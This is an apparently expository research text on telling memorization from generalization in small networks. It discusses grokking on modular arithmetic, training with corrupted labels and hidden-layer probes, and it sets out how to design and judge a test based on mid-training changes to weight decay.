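Researchers can check a test for memorization only on networks whose solutions they already know by other means. Small networks trained on modular arithmetic are the best for this, because researchers know what the general solution looks like inside them.

### Losses with and without the rule

Nanda and colleagues' addition network gives each possible answer a score. Taken over all input pairs, these scores are a sum of waves of different frequencies, of which the finished network's rule uses five. This gives two ways to examine a checkpoint from earlier in training:

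- **Restricted loss** keeps a constant and the waves that the rule uses, and discards the rest. It is low if the rule alone gives good answers.
- **Excluded loss** discards the five frequencies and keeps everything else. Nanda and colleagues measured it on the training pairs. It is low if the network can fit those pairs without the rule.

A memorized solution should be spread over many frequencies, so removing five of them should do little harm. In the finished network, removing the parts of the internal signal that carry the five frequencies raised the loss from almost zero to 5.27, which is higher than the 4.73 from guessing uniformly among 113 answers.

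Excluded loss fell while the network memorized, then rose as it built the rule, although the ordinary training loss stayed flat. The network's correct answers on the training pairs therefore relied increasingly on the rule. An experimenter could check whether the response to a mid-training change follows the same gradual curve.

Because the five frequencies come from the finished network, neither loss applies directly to a network that never generalizes. Changing a setting early might also lead a branch to use different frequencies from its control, so the experimenter would have to identify the frequencies separately in each branch.

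### Training on false answers

When some training answers are false, accuracy on them measures memorization, while test accuracy measures generalization. In Doshi and colleagues' networks, which trained on additions modulo 97, the balance depended on weight decay and on the data:

| Training conditions | False training answers | Test pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 35% false answers, no decay | Memorized | Correct |
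| 35% false answers, decay of 5 | Partly memorized | Correct |
| 35% false answers, decay of 15 | Not memorized | Correct |
| Very little data or very many false answers | Memorized | Near chance |

With a decay of 15, training accuracy ended near 65 percent, because the network gave the true answers to the pairs with false labels.

Doshi and colleagues also measured how periodic each neuron's weights were, which is how they chose the neurons to delete in their pruning experiment. If $\tilde u_j$ is the strength of frequency $j$ in a set of weights, the score is

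$$\frac{\sum_j |\tilde u_j|^4}{\big(\sum_j |\tilde u_j|^2\big)^2}$$

A neuron's score equals 1 if a single frequency accounts for all its weights, and 1/97 if all 97 frequencies contribute equally. Without weight decay, the memorizing neurons formed a distinct low-scoring group, which a weight decay of 15 almost eliminated. Batch normalization also reduced memorization, but it left the low-scoring neurons in place and weakened their output. Counting low-scoring neurons can therefore overstate how much a network memorizes, so accuracy on the false answers is a useful check.

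An experimenter could run a branch experiment on these networks by taking one that has learned both the rule and the false answers, raising weight decay in one copy, and tracking the two accuracies. Doshi and colleagues kept weight decay fixed throughout each run, but their results suggest what would happen. Their regularized networks first fitted all the training answers, then learned the rule, and finally lost the false answers while test accuracy stayed high. With a weight decay of 20, however, a network learned the rule and then lost that too as its weights shrank toward zero, so a strong enough change can destroy either kind of solution.

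Even a clear result might not apply to networks trained on correct answers. Strengthening the rule works against a false answer because it is an exception to the rule, but a memorized true answer doesn't conflict with the rule and may respond differently.

### General information in networks that memorized

A network's outputs can suggest memorization even when its hidden layers contain information that generalizes to new examples. *Decoding Generalization from Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (Ketha and Ramaswamy, 2025) describes image classifiers trained on partly random labels. In the most informative condition, each label had an 80 percent chance of being replaced by a random one, which made about 72 percent of the labels wrong. A network trained on handwritten digits with these labels classified only 34 percent of test images correctly.

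The researchers then built a probe, a simple classifier that uses the activations of one hidden layer. For each class, it finds the main directions in which training images with that label vary, and it assigns a new image to the class whose directions fit it best. Using the same corrupted labels, the probe classified over 80 percent of test digits correctly. On pictures of clothing, it reached about 75 percent, while the network reached 25 percent. Across eight combinations of network and dataset, with 20 to 80 percent corruption, a probe on at least one layer beat the network in every case but one.

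The probe may do well because the wrong labels partly cancel out. Among the images labeled "3", about 28 percent are threes, and about 8 percent come from each of the other digits. A simple summary of the group therefore still resembles a three, but a network that fits every label must also learn the wrong ones.

The probe's success doesn't show that training created general features, because the probe also scored well above chance on untrained networks (Ketha and Ramaswamy, 2026, *On the Dynamics & Transferability of Latent Generalization during Memorization*). For handwritten digits at 80 percent corruption, the best layer of an untrained network even gave higher accuracy than the best layer of a trained one. The digit images are probably distinct enough that random features preserve most of the differences between them.

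The same work shows that a network's accuracy can depend heavily on its final layer. Ketha and Ramaswamy built a second probe with one vector per class and replaced the network's final-layer weights with these vectors. In many networks, this raised test accuracy without further training. Accuracy on the corrupted training labels fell to roughly the share of labels that were correct. In ResNet-18, however, the replacement often lowered test accuracy.

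They also made this replacement at epoch 40 and then trained for another 60 epochs on the corrupted labels. Test accuracy typically rose immediately and often fell again, though usually not as far as in the unchanged network. One network soon followed almost the same path as its control, and another ended up worse. Each result comes from a single run.

Test accuracy may improve after a change in learning rate or weight decay because the final layer makes better use of existing features. An experimenter can check this by training a new final layer on the features of the checkpoint saved before the change. If that already gives the higher accuracy, the change probably didn't create the features responsible.

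### Features and the final classifier in grokking

Chou, Uzdelewicz and colleagues (2026), in *Two Speeds of Learning*, separated features from the final layer in grokking networks by writing each network as $f(x) = W\phi(x)$, where $\phi(x)$ is the set of features just before the final layer and $W$ is the final classifier. The tasks were modular addition, combining rearrangements of five objects, and sparse parity.

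They measured the quality of the features by projecting them at random onto fewer and fewer dimensions and recording the smallest number of dimensions at which flat boundaries could still separate the classes at least half the time. A lower number means that the classes are easier to separate. The number fell gradually throughout training, and roughly 5 to 50 percent of the total fall on test examples came before test accuracy began to rise. Features useful for new examples were therefore already developing during the plateau.

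Chou and colleagues conclude that the final classifier is tied to the training data during this period. They base this on a measure of how well gradient steps on $W$ would move it toward the correct labels. After the networks had fitted their training data, this measure was much better for training than for test examples. The gap was far smaller in comparison runs without delayed generalization.

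For a linear final layer, the measure depends on $\phi(x)\cdot\phi(x')$, the similarity between the features of two inputs, and not on the layer's current weights $W$. The gap shows that the features were better organized for training examples than for new ones, which is only indirect evidence about the classifier.

Features don't always improve this gradually. *Delays in generalization* found that the geometry of image classifiers' features changed sharply at the same time as test accuracy.

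 The same study found no such jump in networks that generalized without a delay.

A late rise in test accuracy can also mislead. Chou and colleagues re-examined a known example of grokking on handwritten digits, in which a network trains on only 1,000 images and starts with weights more than four times their usual size. The network's features were getting worse before test accuracy rose, and its final accuracy was only about 80 percent. With standard settings, both the delay and the decline in features disappeared. Networks trained this way, including Prakash and Martin's digit network, which used a similar setup, are therefore poor reference cases for a general solution.

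### A paired experiment with a control

*Weight Decay Regimes in Grokking Transformers* offers a good model for comparing a change with a control. It asks whether the later specialization of attention heads depends on their individual patterns or only on the size of the weights. The experiment planned 60 runs, with ten seeds at two decay strengths and three versions of each:

- an unchanged control
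- a version with two of its eight attention heads re-initialized
- a version with its weight norm clipped at the same epoch.

The study tested three hypotheses, which were set before the outcomes were examined but not publicly registered. They were that re-initialization would reduce the peak difference between heads, that it would not prevent generalization, and that clipping would not have the same effect. All the runs generalized except one clipped run, which was excluded because of a numerical failure. The table gives the differences in peak variation between heads, pooled over both decay strengths.

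| Comparison | Difference | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Re-initialized minus control | −0.038 | −0.057 to −0.020 |
| Clipped minus control | −0.017 | −0.036 to 0.0005 |
| Clipped minus re-initialized | 0.023 | −0.004 to 0.044 |

The pooled data don't establish that re-initialization and clipping differ in effect, even though the first two rows might suggest that only re-initialization has one. The third row compares the two changes directly, and its interval includes zero. They did differ clearly at the higher decay strength, but the study treats that comparison as exploratory.

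The study also trained a statistical model to predict whether a network would keep its general solution, using measurements taken at epoch 1,000 in 998 runs. To count as predictive, the model had to score at least 0.85 on new runs, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. It scored 0.799 on 50 runs with new seeds and new weight decay values, so the study calls the measurements correlated with the outcome but not predictive. The weight decay setting contributed more to the predictions than any measurement of the network did.

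### Designing a decisive test

A decisive test of whether the response to a mid-training change identifies memorization could work as follows:

1. Train networks that fit their data equally well but hold a memorized solution, a general solution or a mixture. Confirm which is which with excluded loss, false answers or neuron pruning.
2. Copy each checkpoint, including its optimizer state, into a control and several branches. Raise and lower the chosen setting by several amounts.
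3. Add branches that reproduce the change in effective learning rate without the change in weight decay.
4. Measure an outcome that doesn't require the network to generalize, such as training loss after a fixed number of steps.
5. Use some of the networks to choose a cutoff, write it down, and apply it to networks with new seeds, settings and tasks.

Choosing the reference networks in step 1 is the hardest part. Networks trained on random answers certainly memorize, but their data has no rule to find, so if they respond differently, the cause could be the data rather than the solution the network currently uses. A better comparison uses networks with the same data and training time, only some of which have generalized, such as the full set of parity-matching runs. The two groups should also have similar weight norms and training losses, or the test may detect differences in those instead.

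Testing several sizes of change helps distinguish a weak response from a damaged network, because a small change may have no measurable effect and a large one may destroy any solution. The networks known to have memorized their data show which sizes are large enough. Runs must also be long enough to tell a delay from a permanent failure.

For step 3, suppose stronger decay reduces the weight norm from 50 to 45 in a network trained with AdamW. The effective learning rate, $\eta/\|\theta\|$, then rises by 11 percent. In a comparison branch whose norm stays at 50, the experimenter can match this by raising the learning rate from 0.001 to 0.00111. The experimenter should also lower the decay coefficient from 1 to 0.9 to keep $\eta\lambda$ at 0.001. If both branches respond the same way, larger effective steps probably explain the response. The match is exact only for scale-invariant networks,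 and the experimenter must update it as the norms change.

The test also needs many independently trained networks, because hundreds of checkpoints from one run share the same history. Pearce and colleagues at Google PAIR trained nine networks for each combination of settings because the results were noisy. Nine is still a small number for estimating an error rate. If a test detects 9 of 10 memorizing networks, the 95 percent confidence interval for its true success rate runs from about 60 to 98 percent. If it detects 90 of 100, the interval narrows to about 83 to 94 percent.

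Finally, the test's verdict should be more accurate than a simple prediction from the training settings, training loss and weight norm, because otherwise the branched training runs use extra compute without adding information.

### How often an alarm would be right

A test that works well on a balanced set of reference networks can still give mostly false alarms elsewhere. Suppose that a test catches 90 percent of memorizing networks and wrongly flags 30 percent of the others. An experimenter applies it to 1,000 networks, of which 10 percent have memorized their data:

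| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memorizing networks | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Other networks | 270 | 630 | 900 |
| Total | 360 | 640 | 1,000 |

Only 90 of the 360 alarms, or 25 percent, are right. If half of the networks had memorized their data, as in a balanced laboratory sample, 75 percent of the alarms would be right.

The test is more useful for ruling memorization out. Of the 640 networks it doesn't flag, 10 have memorized their data, so a negative result lowers the probability of memorization from 10 percent to 1.6 percent. For 90 percent of its flags to be correct at this base rate, the test could wrongly flag only about 1.1 percent of the networks that haven't memorized their data.
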